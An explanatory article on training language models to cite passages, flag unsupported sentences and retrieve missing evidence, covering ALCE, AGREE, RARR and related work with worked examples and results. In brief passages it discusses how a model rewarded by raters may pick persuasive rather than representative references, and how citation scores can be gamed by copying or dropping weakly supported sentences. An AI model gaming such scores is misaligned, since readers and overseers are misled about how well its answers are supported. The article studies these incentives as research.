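# Training language models to cite sources, flag unsupported statements and retrieve missing evidence

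## Grounded answers, citations and how support is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write text from a very large body of existing text. Many people now ask one questions they would once have typed into a search engine, and it answers in fluent prose. Some sentences in an answer may be based on a document, some on patterns learned in training and some on nothing at all, but they all read the same. Researchers call the plausible but unfounded sentences hallucinations. One response is to have the model cite a supporting text for each sentence, so that readers can check it. Developers can train a model to do this, to list the sentences that its sources do not support, and to search again for evidence on those sentences before it answers.

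A reader can look up one doubtful sentence, but someone who relies on a language model's answers every day, or oversees a system that writes thousands of them, cannot check every sentence unaided. Citations make each check easier, but only if they are present and correct. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) measured how often this was true of four commercial search engines that wrote cited answers (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat). They put 1,450 queries to each engine in February and March 2023, and 34 human annotators judged the results. The annotators found the answers fluent and useful, but on average the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

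Those figures describe products of early 2023, but another finding from the same audit is less dated. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96, though across only four products), so a reader's impression of an answer was a poor guide to its support. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains the pattern. An engine that copies sentences from a web page gets its citations right almost automatically, but the copied sentences often fit the question badly.

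### Retrieval, passages and parametric knowledge

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without consulting a source. It comes without references, so a model that answers from it alone has nothing to cite. Retrieval-augmented generation provides documents to cite by connecting the model to a searchable store of text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the term. People can inspect and revise the store, and the 2020 experiments showed that replacing it updates what the system knows. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) notes that retrieval requires extra storage and more computation for each answer.

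An engineer first splits a collection of documents, the corpus, into passages, often of about 100 words. When a query arrives, a retriever scores the passages for relevance and returns the best few. The model then receives the query with these passages and writes its answer. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, chose 100-word passages over the whole web pages that Bing Chat cited, because people can verify short passages more easily and more of them fit into the limited text a model can take in at once.

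A model given retrieved passages can still draw on facts stored in its weights, and it can mix facts from both sources in one sentence. Early retrieval-augmented models gave no explicit citations to show which facts came from the passages. A person or an automated system therefore has to compare each sentence with the passage meant to support it.

### Supported and true

That comparison needs a definition of support. Both Liu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues took theirs from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which calls its standard Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement *s*, understood as of a certain time, meets this standard if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the set of passages that the system supplies with the statement.

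Rashkin and colleagues use George Harrison as their running example. A passage gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes the test, although the passage never mentions his age, because the hearer can work it out from the dates. In a conversation the model might write only "he was 25 years old". The meaning of that sentence depends on the conversation, so the judge must first restate it with the name and occasion filled in, then test the restatement. Rashkin and colleagues had their annotators do this in two stages and hid the source during the first, since annotators who can see the source may use it to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out. In the second stage, an output failed if it changed even a slight detail or left out important context.

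Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude factuality from the standard. They treat the source as given and leave its quality to other measures. A statement is grounded if an identified passage supports it, and unsupported if no available passage does. A grounded statement can therefore be false, because the passage may be wrong, and an unsupported statement may be true.

An answer can be supported by its source without being true. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model trained to back each answer with a verbatim quotation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, human raters judged 59.3% of its answers to be plausible and supported by the quotation. The same answers scored 22.2% when judged for literal truth and informativeness. Asked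 what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of *Fahrenheit 451*.

These are trick questions, and the gap on ordinary ones is presumably smaller. But Menick and colleagues point to a difficulty that isn't limited to trick questions. If no web page denies that Red Bull makes wings grow, a model that must quote can easily find support for the false answer but none for the true one. Negative claims in general are hard to support with quotations. To support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a model would have to list the occupations of all of them. A support test can also miss selective quotation, since a study can fully support a claim while several failed replications go unmentioned. The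 test checks whether a reader can trace a claim to a text, but the reader still has to judge the text.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Human judges are slow and expensive, and two teams that hire different judges cannot easily compare results. Gao and colleagues built ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation) to automate the judging. The benchmark takes 1,000 questions from each of three existing datasets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists, and ELI5 has "why" and "how" questions from a Reddit forum. The corpus for ASQA and QAMPARI is Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages, and the corpus for ELI5 is a filtered web crawl, split into 899 million. The system being tested retrieves passages, writes an answer and cites at most three passages for each sentence.

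An entailment model then replaces the human judge. This classifier, also called a natural language inference model, scores whether a passage supports a statement. ALCE uses one called TRUE and treats its output as a yes or a no. The function φ(*C*, *s*) equals 1 if the passages *C*, joined end to end, support the statement *s*, and 0 if they do not.

Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that are supported by their cited passages taken together. A statement *s* counts as supported if it has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, where *C* is its full set of citations.

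Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their statement. ALCE defines it by exclusion. A citation *c* is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- the passage *c* alone does not support the statement: φ(*c*, *s*) = 0;
- the remaining citations support the statement without it: φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The answer's precision is the average of its citations' scores.

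Suppose that a model writes four sentences about an imaginary lighthouse, with passages A to E to draw on.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1871. | A (the opening year) | 1 | A |
| The tower is 31 metres tall, and its light reaches 20 nautical miles. | B (the height), C (the range) | 1 | B and C |
| The last keeper left in 1984. | D (the keeper's departure), E (the harbour's fishing trade) | 1 | D |
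| About 40,000 people visit each year. | none | 0 | none |

Three of the four sentences are supported, so citation recall is 75%. Four of the five citations score 1, so citation precision is 80%. Passage B does not support the whole second sentence on its own, because it lacks the range of the light. But it is not irrelevant, because C alone does not support the sentence either. Passage E is irrelevant because it has no bearing on the keeper and D is sufficient without it. The uncited sentence about visitors lowers recall but does not affect precision. Both measures are needed because a model that cites only when the match is obvious can have high precision but poor recall, while one that cites everything can have high recall but poor precision. Liu and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, which is about 77% in the lighthouse example.

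The precision test has a known flaw. It can count citations as irrelevant when two of them support the same part of a sentence. In the example, if the model adds to the second sentence a passage F that gives the tower's height, as B already does, F counts as irrelevant because it does not support the sentence alone and B and C support it without F. But B now counts as irrelevant too, because C and F support the sentence without B. Precision drops from four in five to three in six, although the model has only added a second source for a correct fact. Liu and colleagues gave human judges a rule that avoids this. It accepts a citation that supports part of a statement, as long as the citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. Under that rule, the longer list scores five in six. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They knew of no model that could recognise partial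 support, and they got poor results when they prompted ChatGPT to do it.

On a sample of answers, ALCE's automatic judge, an entailment model, matched human judgments 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% of the time for precision. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. This agreement is good enough to rank systems that differ widely, but the judge's errors matter more once a developer trains a system against its judgments.

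A system can also easily get high citation scores without answering well. Gao and colleagues tested one that returned the first two sentences of the top retrieved passage and cited that passage. Its citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, but it scored 18.9 for correctness, compared with 40.4 for ChatGPT. ALCE therefore reports correctness and fluency alongside citation scores, which on their own are weak evidence of answer quality.

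### Prompting for citations, and citing afterwards

Before anyone used automatic data to train a model to cite sources, there were two common ways to obtain citations. The simpler one is to ask for them in the prompt. ALCE's basic prompt contains an instruction to cite, two worked examples and the five passages the retriever ranked highest, and the model includes citations as it writes its answer.

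The alternative is post-hoc attribution, which means finding a supporting passage for a statement after the model has written it. In ALCE's version, the model answers without any passages. For each sentence in the answer, the retriever then searches the 100 passages that best match the question and attaches the one closest to the sentence.

Gao and colleagues tested both with the ChatGPT of March 2023:

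| Questions | Method | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | passages first | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| ASQA | cited afterwards | 38.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| ELI5 | passages first | 12.0 | 51.1 | 50.0 |
| ELI5 | cited afterwards | 18.6 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| QAMPARI | passages first | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.9 |
| QAMPARI | cited afterwards | 32.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

(Correctness has a different definition for each dataset, so it is comparable only within one. For QAMPARI it is the recall of listed answers, with five correct answers counting as full marks.)

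On ASQA, where a typical question is when the US broke away from England, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6 when it read passages before answering and 26.7 when it answered from memory and added citations afterwards. Its answers were about equally correct either way, and on the other two datasets the answers from memory covered more of the right content, so worse answers do not explain the low citation recall. Gao and colleagues read the outputs and found that irrelevant passages made the model's answers worse. They also found that answers from memory were often correct but worded so differently from the retrieved passages that the retriever could not find a good match.

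The comparison is somewhat unfair to post-hoc attribution because the retriever chose passages by similarity, and a passage can resemble a sentence without supporting it. Choosing passages with an entailment model should work better, but the method would still depend on the language model already knowing the answer. In *Effective large language model adaptation for improved grounding*, Ye and Sun (2024) say the method's main weakness is that it does not extend well to facts outside the model's knowledge.

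Prompting also had limits in 2023. GPT-4, the stronger model, reached a citation recall of only 68.5 on ASQA with the same five passages. LLaMA-13B, an open model not trained to follow instructions, reached 10.6 with three passages; it could copy facts from them but often cited the wrong passage or none. When Gao and colleagues sampled four answers from ChatGPT and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall, the score on ASQA rose from 73.6 to 84.8. Human judges found a smaller improvement, from 74.7 to 79.3 on the sample they rated. If a model's samples already include well-cited answers, a developer can collect them and train on them.

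### Training for answers that people can check

The earliest attempts at such training relied on people. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model searched, followed links, copied extracts to use as references and wrote its answer from them. It learned from about 6,000 human demonstrations and about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers. Judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

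Nakano and colleagues had the model cite references to help human raters judge its answers. They argue that it is much easier to rate how well a set of sources supports a claim than to rate whether an arbitrary claim is true, so the ratings become more accurate and raters agree more often. They also recognized that a model rewarded for convincing raters has an incentive to choose persuasive references, whether or not those references represent the evidence fairly. Citations also make an answer look authoritative, which may lead users to rely on it too much.

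GopherCite, which followed in 2022, had the narrower task of giving one answer with one supporting quotation, and a decoding rule kept every quotation verbatim. Menick and colleagues trained a reward model, which predicts human preferences, on 33,242 rated pairs of responses. They used it both to train GopherCite further and to choose among sampled answers. Raters found the best versions' answers plausible and supported 80% of the time on a small set of factual questions and 67% of the time on a small set from ELI5. When the system declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest reward model scores, these rates rose to about 90% and 80%.

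Both projects needed a large, steady supply of human judgements, and in 2023 Gao and colleagues still named the lack of training data as the obstacle to teaching models to cite. *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoided this obstacle by using an entailment model instead of human raters. It describes AGREE (Adaptation for GRounding EnhancEment), a system from Google Cloud AI and the University of Texas at Austin. The unmodified base model first writes several uncited answers to each query from retrieved passages. The entailment model attaches to each sentence the passage that best supports it, or none if no passage supports it well enough, and AGREE keeps the answer with the highest average support per sentence. Fine-tuning on these answers produces an adapted model that writes the citations itself and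 ends with a list of its unsupported statements. When serving a query, AGREE uses those statements to search for more passages, from which the adapted model writes a new answer, and repeats this until a fixed budget of model calls runs out.

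## Turning uncited answers into training data with an entailment model

To build AGREE's training data, Ye and colleagues started with 2,500 queries from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches; 1,000 from StrategyQA, whose questions take several unstated steps of reasoning; and 1,000 from FEVER, a dataset of claims to check. All three datasets come with reference answers or labels, but the pipeline doesn't use them, so a developer could run it on any log of user queries, as long as there is a corpus to search.

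### Labelling the sentences

For each query, the retriever GTR-large finds five passages in a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. The base model receives the query and the passages, with an instruction to answer in three to five sentences and mention relevant details from the search results. It may ignore irrelevant results and reuse the sources' wording. The instruction includes no worked examples, partly because they might bias the answers and partly because the adapted model would later have to work without them. The base model then writes four answers, which usually differ because its words are chosen partly at random.

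The pipeline splits each uncited answer into sentences and runs TRUE, the 11-billion-parameter entailment model that ALCE also uses, on every sentence-passage pair. Each query has five passages and four answers of three to five sentences, so it needs 60 to 100 support scores. All 4,500 queries together need roughly 270,000 to 450,000, more than ten times the number of comparisons that WebGPT's human raters made.

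A sentence's highest score decides its label. The main text of the paper describes a single threshold, so that every sentence either gets a citation or counts as unsupported. The appendix gives two:

- If the highest score is above 0.7, the sentence cites the passage with that score.
- If no passage scores above 0.5, the sentence goes on the list of unsupported statements.

A sentence whose best score lies between 0.5 and 0.7 gets neither a citation nor a flag. Ye and colleagues require a score of 0.7 for a citation to make the citations more precise, while 0.5 is the entailment model's own boundary between support and no support. They do not report how many sentences fall in this range.

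One of their published training examples contains a sentence that is neither cited nor listed as unsupported. The question, from StrategyQA, is whether Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, could have seen the bald spot of Frankenstein's monster from above. The selected answer cites one passage for the monster's bald head and another for the height of John Bloom, an actor who played him. It lists the statement that Wadlow was 8 feet 11 inches tall as unsupported. That statement is true, but none of the five passages is about him. The opening sentence, which answers the question by saying that he could, has no citation and isn't on the unsupported list either. If the pipeline followed its own thresholds, that sentence must have scored between 0.5 and 0.7. The prompt in the same example tells the model to list sentences without citations, so the selected answer doesn't follow the prompt.

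A pipeline can give borderline cases a label of their own. *SemanticCite* (2025) uses GPT-4 to sort citations into four classes (supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain) and trains a classifier on the results.

AGREE's procedure also attaches at most one passage to each sentence, so no training example contains a sentence with two citations. It would probably leave the lighthouse sentence from the previous section uncited, because that sentence needed one passage for the tower's height and another for the range of its light.

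### Choosing one answer of four

With its citations in place, each answer gets a grounding score:

*G*(*A*, *C*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ φ(*Eᵢ*, *sᵢ*)

Here *s*₁ to *sₙ* are the sentences of answer *A*, and *C* is its set of citations. *Eᵢ* is the passages cited for sentence *sᵢ*, joined end to end, and φ is the support score. ALCE turns φ into a yes or a no, but AGREE uses the full range from 0 to 1. The pipeline keeps the answer with the highest *G* and discards the other three. The formula doesn't specify a value for a sentence without a citation, and the example below counts it as 0.

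Suppose that a user asks why the imaginary Tarnbeck railway closed. Passage 1 says that the line opened in 1889 to carry slate and closed in 1952. Passage 2 says that the local quarry began to send its slate by lorry in 1946. Passage 3 describes a footpath along the old trackbed. The base model writes two answers, and the entailment model produces these (invented) scores:

| Answer | Sentence | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Label |
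|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The railway closed in 1952. | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 | cites 1 |
| A | The quarry had switched to lorries, which left the line with little traffic. | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.01 | none |
| A | The last train ran on a Saturday. | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | unsupported |
| B | The railway opened in 1889 to carry slate. | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.01 | cites 1 |
| B | The railway closed in 1952. | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 | cites 1 |
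| B | The old trackbed is now a footpath. | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 | cites 3 |

Answer A has one citation and one unsupported statement. Its second sentence gets neither label, because passage 2 mentions the lorries but not the loss of traffic. Its grounding score is (0.97 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.32. Answer B has three citations and no unsupported statements, and it scores (0.98 + 0.97 + 0.99)/3, or 0.98. The pipeline keeps B, and would still do so if A's uncited sentences were counted at their best raw scores, which would raise A's score only to 0.55.

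B is the better-supported answer, but it never says why the railway closed. I.e. the score measures support and nothing else.

### Staying close to the base model

Ye and colleagues describe the aim behind this procedure as an optimisation problem. Write *M*ᴮ for the base model, *M*ᴬ for the adapted model, *Q* for the query and *D* for the corpus. The adapted model should maximise

E₍*A*,*C*₎∼*M*ᴬ(·|*Q*,*D*) [ *M*ᴮ(*A* | *Q*, *D*) · **1**{*G*(*A*, *C*) ≥ τ} ]

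The last factor is 1 if the answer's grounding score is at least τ, and 0 otherwise. Only answers that reach this minimum contribute to the objective, and each contributes the probability that the base model gave it. A grounding score above τ doesn't increase the contribution, so the objective is highest for whichever of these answers the base model was most likely to generate.

The actual selection rule is simpler and differs in both respects. It takes the best-grounded of four samples, whether or not that answer is typical, and sets no minimum score. If all four answers to a query are poorly supported, the least bad one still goes into the training set. Ye and colleagues accept this deliberately, since the model needs examples with unsupported statements to learn to list them. A minimum makes more sense where a bad answer would do lasting damage. *Bidirectional RAG* (2025) uses much the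 same average, taking the best passage for each sentence, to decide which of a system's answers may enter its own document store. It requires a score of at least 0.65.

In AGREE, sampling does the work of keeping the model close to its old self. The pipeline can only choose an answer that the base model has just written. The chance that it chooses a particular answer cannot exceed the chance that this answer turns up among the four samples, which is at most four times the chance of drawing it once. So selection can make no answer more than four times as likely as it was before. A reference answer from a person or from another model has no such limit. The base model may have given that text almost no probability, and training on it would change style, length and factual content along with citation habits. (The limit applies to the training data. Fine-tuning on that data could still move the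 model further.)

Sampling from the base model also limits the training data. If the model rarely writes a well-supported answer to some kind of question, four samples will seldom include one. Ye and colleagues also trained Llama 2 13B on answers from text-bison, the stronger of their two base models. This provides better-supported examples but loses the protection against drift.

### Caution and copying

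The railway example uses invented scores to illustrate a failure, so it cannot show how often that failure happens. But because *G* is an average, removing a sentence with below-average support always raises an answer's score. Answer A would score 0.97 without its last two sentences. The score also favours copying from the passage, which the prompt permits, because no sentence is easier to support than a copied one.

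A published training example from Natural Questions fits both patterns. The user asks what kind of sentence contains an independent clause and a dependent clause. The selected answer copies a sentence word for word from one passage, lightly rewords a second passage, and stops there, although the prompt asked for three to five sentences. A preference for safe sentences would produce an answer like this, but one example is weak evidence, and the answer is a good one for a grammar definition.

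A closely related test in ALCE gives better evidence on whether the rule favours short or evasive answers. Gao and colleagues kept the best-cited of four ChatGPT answers, which raised citation recall on ASQA from 73.6 to 84.8. Length and correctness should have dropped if the rule favoured such answers, but average length went from 40.0 to 40.8 words and correctness from 40.4 to 40.2. On ELI5, citation recall rose from 51.1 to 69.3 while correctness slipped from 12.0 to 11.4. On QAMPARI, citation recall hardly improved (20.5 to 21.2), and correctness rose by two points. Gao and colleagues ran the test only once per dataset because of its cost, so the small differences may be noise.

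These results suggest that choosing among four samples does not make answers noticeably more evasive. They are weaker evidence about AGREE, because ChatGPT wrote its own citations in ALCE, often badly, and part of the gain there came from picking answers with better-placed citations. In AGREE, the entailment model has already found the best passage for every sentence, so the four answers differ in score only because their sentences differ, and selection can act only on content and wording. Neither measure detects copying. An answer can keep its length and correctness while taking more of its phrasing from the source, and neither paper reports how much text the selected answers share with their passages.

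The ALCE experiment also shows what selection does to the score itself. Human judges rated a sample of the same answers for citation recall:

| Questions | Measured by | One answer | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | ALCE | 75.3 | 83.9 |
| ASQA | human judges | 74.7 | 79.3 |
| ELI5 | ALCE | 52.8 | 63.0 |
| ELI5 | human judges | 50.8 | 59.7 |

The automatic and human figures are within two points of each other before selection, but afterwards the automatic figure is higher than the human one by 4.6 points on ASQA and 3.3 points on ELI5. The rule picks both well-supported answers and ones that the entailment model has overrated. AGREE uses the same entailment model to select answers, so its training answers are probably somewhat less well supported than their grounding scores indicate.

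A developer can avoid the preference for safe wording by keeping the text fixed and changing only the citations. *SelfCite* (2025) samples several sets of citations for each statement and keeps the highest-scoring set. It scores the sets by removing parts of the context, without an outside judge. This method can improve the citations but cannot remove an unsupported statement.

### Editing the answer to fit the evidence

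AGREE leaves each sentence as the base model wrote it and adds a label, whereas an earlier system, *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), rewrites the sentence. This Gao is not the one who led ALCE. RARR starts with a finished answer from any language model. A second model, PaLM, prompted with a few examples, writes questions that cover the answer's claims. For each question, the system runs a Google search, cuts the top five pages into four-sentence windows and keeps the most relevant window. PaLM then compares the answer with each piece of evidence in turn, and edits the text to agree with the evidence only if the two imply different answers to the question. The system rejects any edit that alters more than 50 characters or more than half the text.

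In one case, an answer said an Indian pay commission had submitted its report in 2016. The evidence gave the date as 19 November 2015, so RARR corrected the year and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

Gao, Dai and colleagues measured attribution during development with nearly the same average that AGREE later used for selection: the highest entailment score for each sentence across the evidence, averaged over the sentences. They first rewrote each sentence so that it made sense on its own, which matters for a sentence like "It closed in 1952". Ye and colleagues describe no such step. Copying defeats this measure as it does ALCE's citation scores, since an editor could simply replace the answer with a retrieved document. The RARR team therefore added a preservation score:

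Preservation = intent × max(1 − Lev(*x*, *y*)/length(*x*), 0)

Intent is 1 if human annotators find that the edited text *y* fully keeps the intent of the original *x*, and 0 otherwise. Lev(*x*, *y*) is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other.

The second score turned out to be necessary. On PaLM's answers to Natural Questions, annotators found 35.4% of sentences fully attributable before editing and 43.4% after RARR edited them. EFEC, an older editor fine-tuned on Wikipedia passages, reached 48.3% with the same evidence. But EFEC kept the original intent in only 16% of cases, compared with 90% for RARR, because it often cut several sentences down to one. It was optimising for support, much like answer B in the railway example.

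Support and preservation need not conflict that much. The researchers edited 30 answers by hand until every sentence was attributable, and the results still scored 88% for preservation, so most of RARR's shortfall must come from its searching and editing. Its edits could also introduce errors. *In the Heat of the Night* first aired on NBC, but RARR changed the original network to MeTV after retrieving a page that advertised the series on that channel, which shows reruns. In another answer, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

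The wording of RARR's searches also affected what evidence it found. When the researchers searched with the answer's own sentences, a claim that California produces the most peaches led to an article that repeated it. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article that put South Carolina ahead. AGREE's retrieval loop searches with the unsupported statements, so it also risks finding articles that repeat the claim being checked.

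RARR usually keeps a claim for which it finds no evidence. Some of these claims are harmless but others are made up, and the reader can't tell which unless the system marks them. AGREE marks them in its unsupported list, but it leaves in place false statements that RARR might have fixed. RARR also uses more compute, because it makes several calls to a 540-billion-parameter model for every answer, whereas AGREE runs its entailment model once, while preparing the training data. Gao, Dai and colleagues suggested training a smaller model on synthetic data to reduce the compute RARR needs. PURR, a later system described in the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), uses a small editor model for the revisions.

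### Other automatic sources of citation data

Since 2024, several groups have built citation data in other ways. They train different kinds of system, from models that write cited answers to agents that search for scientific papers, so their published scores cannot be used to rank the methods. A more useful comparison is which of AGREE's limitations each method removes, and with what drawbacks.

The most direct alternative is to have a stronger model write the cited answers. In *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT real search queries with five web documents each and asked for cited answers. They removed answers that ChatGPT itself marked as uninformative, then used a classifier to score how well the citations supported each remaining answer and removed those below a threshold. They had trained the classifier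 on human labels of full, partial or no support from Liu and colleagues' audit of search engines. Nearly 8,000 examples remained.

A check for informativeness might have caught answer B, and a classifier that recognises partial support can help label sentences in AGREE's unlabelled band. However, the trained model imitates ChatGPT's prose as well as its citations, and the developer depends on access to a stronger model. *C²-Cite* (2026) also criticises this line of work in general for relying heavily on strong models or well-designed workflows.

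*Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also uses one model to write examples and another, fine-tuned on human annotations, to filter them. The pipeline downgrades low-scoring examples to coarser citations rather than discarding them all, so a passage that fails as precise evidence can still serve as a general reference.

A more radical approach starts from the evidence. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2025) describes SynQA, a pipeline that selects sentences from Wikipedia and has a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write a question and answer that those sentences support. It then adds up to three similar articles as distractors. The correct citations are known in advance because the model wrote the answer from the selected sentences.

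Radevski and colleagues compared this with the opposite direction, in which language models look at existing questions and answers and vote on the supporting sentences. They trained the same one-billion-parameter model on each kind of data and tested how well it found the sentences that support an answer. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Test set | Labels added to existing answers | Answers written from chosen sentences |
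|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| HotpotQA | 54.3 | 78.2 |
| QuAC | 75.9 | 91.1 |
| CoQA | 62.3 | 74.8 |

The gap is widest on HotpotQA, where the evidence for one answer is often spread across several articles. There, only about half of the sentences picked by the model trained on added labels were correct (a precision of 50.6, compared with 89.6 for SynQA). The voting models that supplied its labels had a precision of 48.1, so the model had largely learned to reproduce their mistakes.

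This is the closest thing to a direct test of adding labels afterwards, as AGREE does, but it did not test AGREE itself. The voting models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the model that wrote SynQA's data. A stronger labeller would have made different mistakes. On HotpotQA, 87.6% of the sentences that the 70-billion-parameter Llama picked were correct, but it found only 37.5% of those it should have. AGREE also uses a dedicated entailment model for an easier task, judging whether one passage supports one sentence. Still, the result suggests that adding labels afterwards works well when one source is enough and much less well when an answer combines several.

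Every answer SynQA generates is meant to be fully supported, so a system like AGREE would find no unsupported statements in the data for its model to learn to list. AGREE's own training data includes such statements without extra work, because the base model's answers normally contain some.

By 2026, developers were also generating data for research agents, which search the web over many steps. *QUEST* (2026) trains these agents on synthetic tasks, using a rubric for each type of task as the training signal. *EG-GRPO* (2026) attaches a list of evidence claims to each synthetic query, then automatically removes claims that are vague, that public web pages cannot verify, or that need substantial inference beyond the retrieved evidence. This makes the remaining claims easier to verify, but it biases the data toward plainly stated facts, because the filter is most likely to remove conclusions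 that an agent has to piece together from several pages.

Scientific papers already contain citation labels written by people. *ReCite* (2026) takes them from the LaTeX source files of 10,893 computer science papers, where commands mark each citation and identify its source. *ATTRICITE* (2026) hides the citation in a passage and trains an agent to find the missing paper. Its main training set has only 350 examples, each included only if at least one search built from the surrounding text finds the right paper. This keeps the task solvable but leaves out citations that are hard to find. Authors cite papers for background or to credit a method as well as to support a claim, so whether a cited paper supports the sentence still needs a separate check, which ReCite trains one of its modules to make.

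## Fine-tuning a model to cite as it writes

After selection in AGREE, Ye and colleagues write out each query, its five passages and its one labelled answer as ordinary text for standard fine-tuning. The input contains an instruction, the query and the five passages, each with a number and a title. The instruction adds two requirements to the one the base model received. The model must cite any passage it uses by putting the passage's number in square brackets, then review its answer and find the sentences without citations. The output contains the answer, with each citation just before the full stop of its sentence, followed by the words "Sentences Not Supported by Citations" and either a list of sentences or "None".

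For the railway query, the training output would be the three sentences of answer B, the first two citing passage 1 and the third citing passage 3, followed by "None". The support scores do not appear in the output. They affect training only through their use in choosing the answer and placing citations and flags.

Fine-tuning looks for the model *M* that maximises

Σ_*Q* log *M*(VERB(*A*\*, *C*\*, *U*\*) | *Q*, *D*)

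Here *A*\* is the selected answer to query *Q*, *C*\* is its citations, *U*\* is its list of unsupported statements, and VERB is the template that turns the three into text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of an output *y* given an input *x* is itself a sum over tokens:

log *M*(*y* | *x*) = Σₜ log *M*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

Fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to produce the bracketed numbers and the closing list, even though every token has the same weight in this sum and an answer of sixty words may have only three citations. This is because the base model wrote the answer, so it already gives most of the wording a high probability. The template also makes the model write a sentence before choosing a passage number for it, and list the unsupported statements last.

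Ye and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix as a small correction. At the rank of 32 they chose for Llama 2, adapting a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix means training 320,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Training the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 took four passes through the data on two A100 graphics processors. They tuned text-bison, a Google model available only over the internet, through Google's tuning service.

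### Results without the retrieval loop

The base models and the results all date from 2023. Of the five test sets, Natural Questions and StrategyQA come from the same sources as the training queries, while ASQA, QAMPARI and a private set of customer-support questions (Enterprise) come from elsewhere. One baseline is few-shot prompting (prompting with worked examples), as in ALCE. The other two use post-hoc attribution, which adds citations after the answer is written. One of these cites the passage that the retriever ranks closest to each sentence, as ALCE does, but the table omits it. The other cites the passage with the highest support score.

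| Test set | Base model | Correctness, prompted | Correctness, tuned | Citation recall, prompted | Citation recall, cited afterwards | Citation recall, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | text-bison | 47.6 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 31.5 | 67.9 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 2 | 45.8 | 47.9 | 42.8 | 26.0 | 50.5 |
| StrategyQA | text-bison | 74.5 | 74.1 | 13.6 | 18.4 | 33.4 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 2 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 20.6 | 12.5 | 25.5 |
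| ASQA | text-bison | 39.5 | 39.5 | 47.3 | 38.0 | 65.9 |
| ASQA | Llama 2 | 35.2 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 33.6 | 50.2 |
| QAMPARI | text-bison | 20.3 | 20.1 | 22.7 | 18.5 | 60.1 |
| QAMPARI | Llama 2 | 21.0 | 17.1 | 10.2 | 28.9 | 40.4 |
| Enterprise | text-bison | – | – | 30.2 | 20.1 | 55.8 |
| Enterprise | Llama 2 | – | – | 30.6 | 18.7 | 50.6 |

(Enterprise has no reference answers, so it has no correctness score.)

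Citation recall was 5 to 37 points higher than with few-shot prompting in all ten comparisons. Citation precision also rose, for example from 49.8 to 70.5 for text-bison on ASQA. The gains were at least as large on the three unfamiliar test sets as on the two familiar ones, so the models had not just learned patterns specific to their training queries. However, TRUE both labelled the training data and scored these answers, so some of the gain may come from a closer fit to TRUE's scoring.

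Recall stayed low on StrategyQA, where only a third of text-bison's sentences had support even after tuning. Answering StrategyQA questions requires drawing a conclusion from several facts, but AGREE's training examples never cite two passages for one sentence. This probably explains part of the low recall.

The results also bear on ALCE's finding that adding citations after writing an answer works badly. Choosing passages by support score instead of similarity nearly doubled text-bison's recall on ASQA, from 19.2 to 38.0, but barely helped on Natural Questions and slightly hurt on StrategyQA. So even with better passage selection, answers written from memory were hard to support from the corpus.

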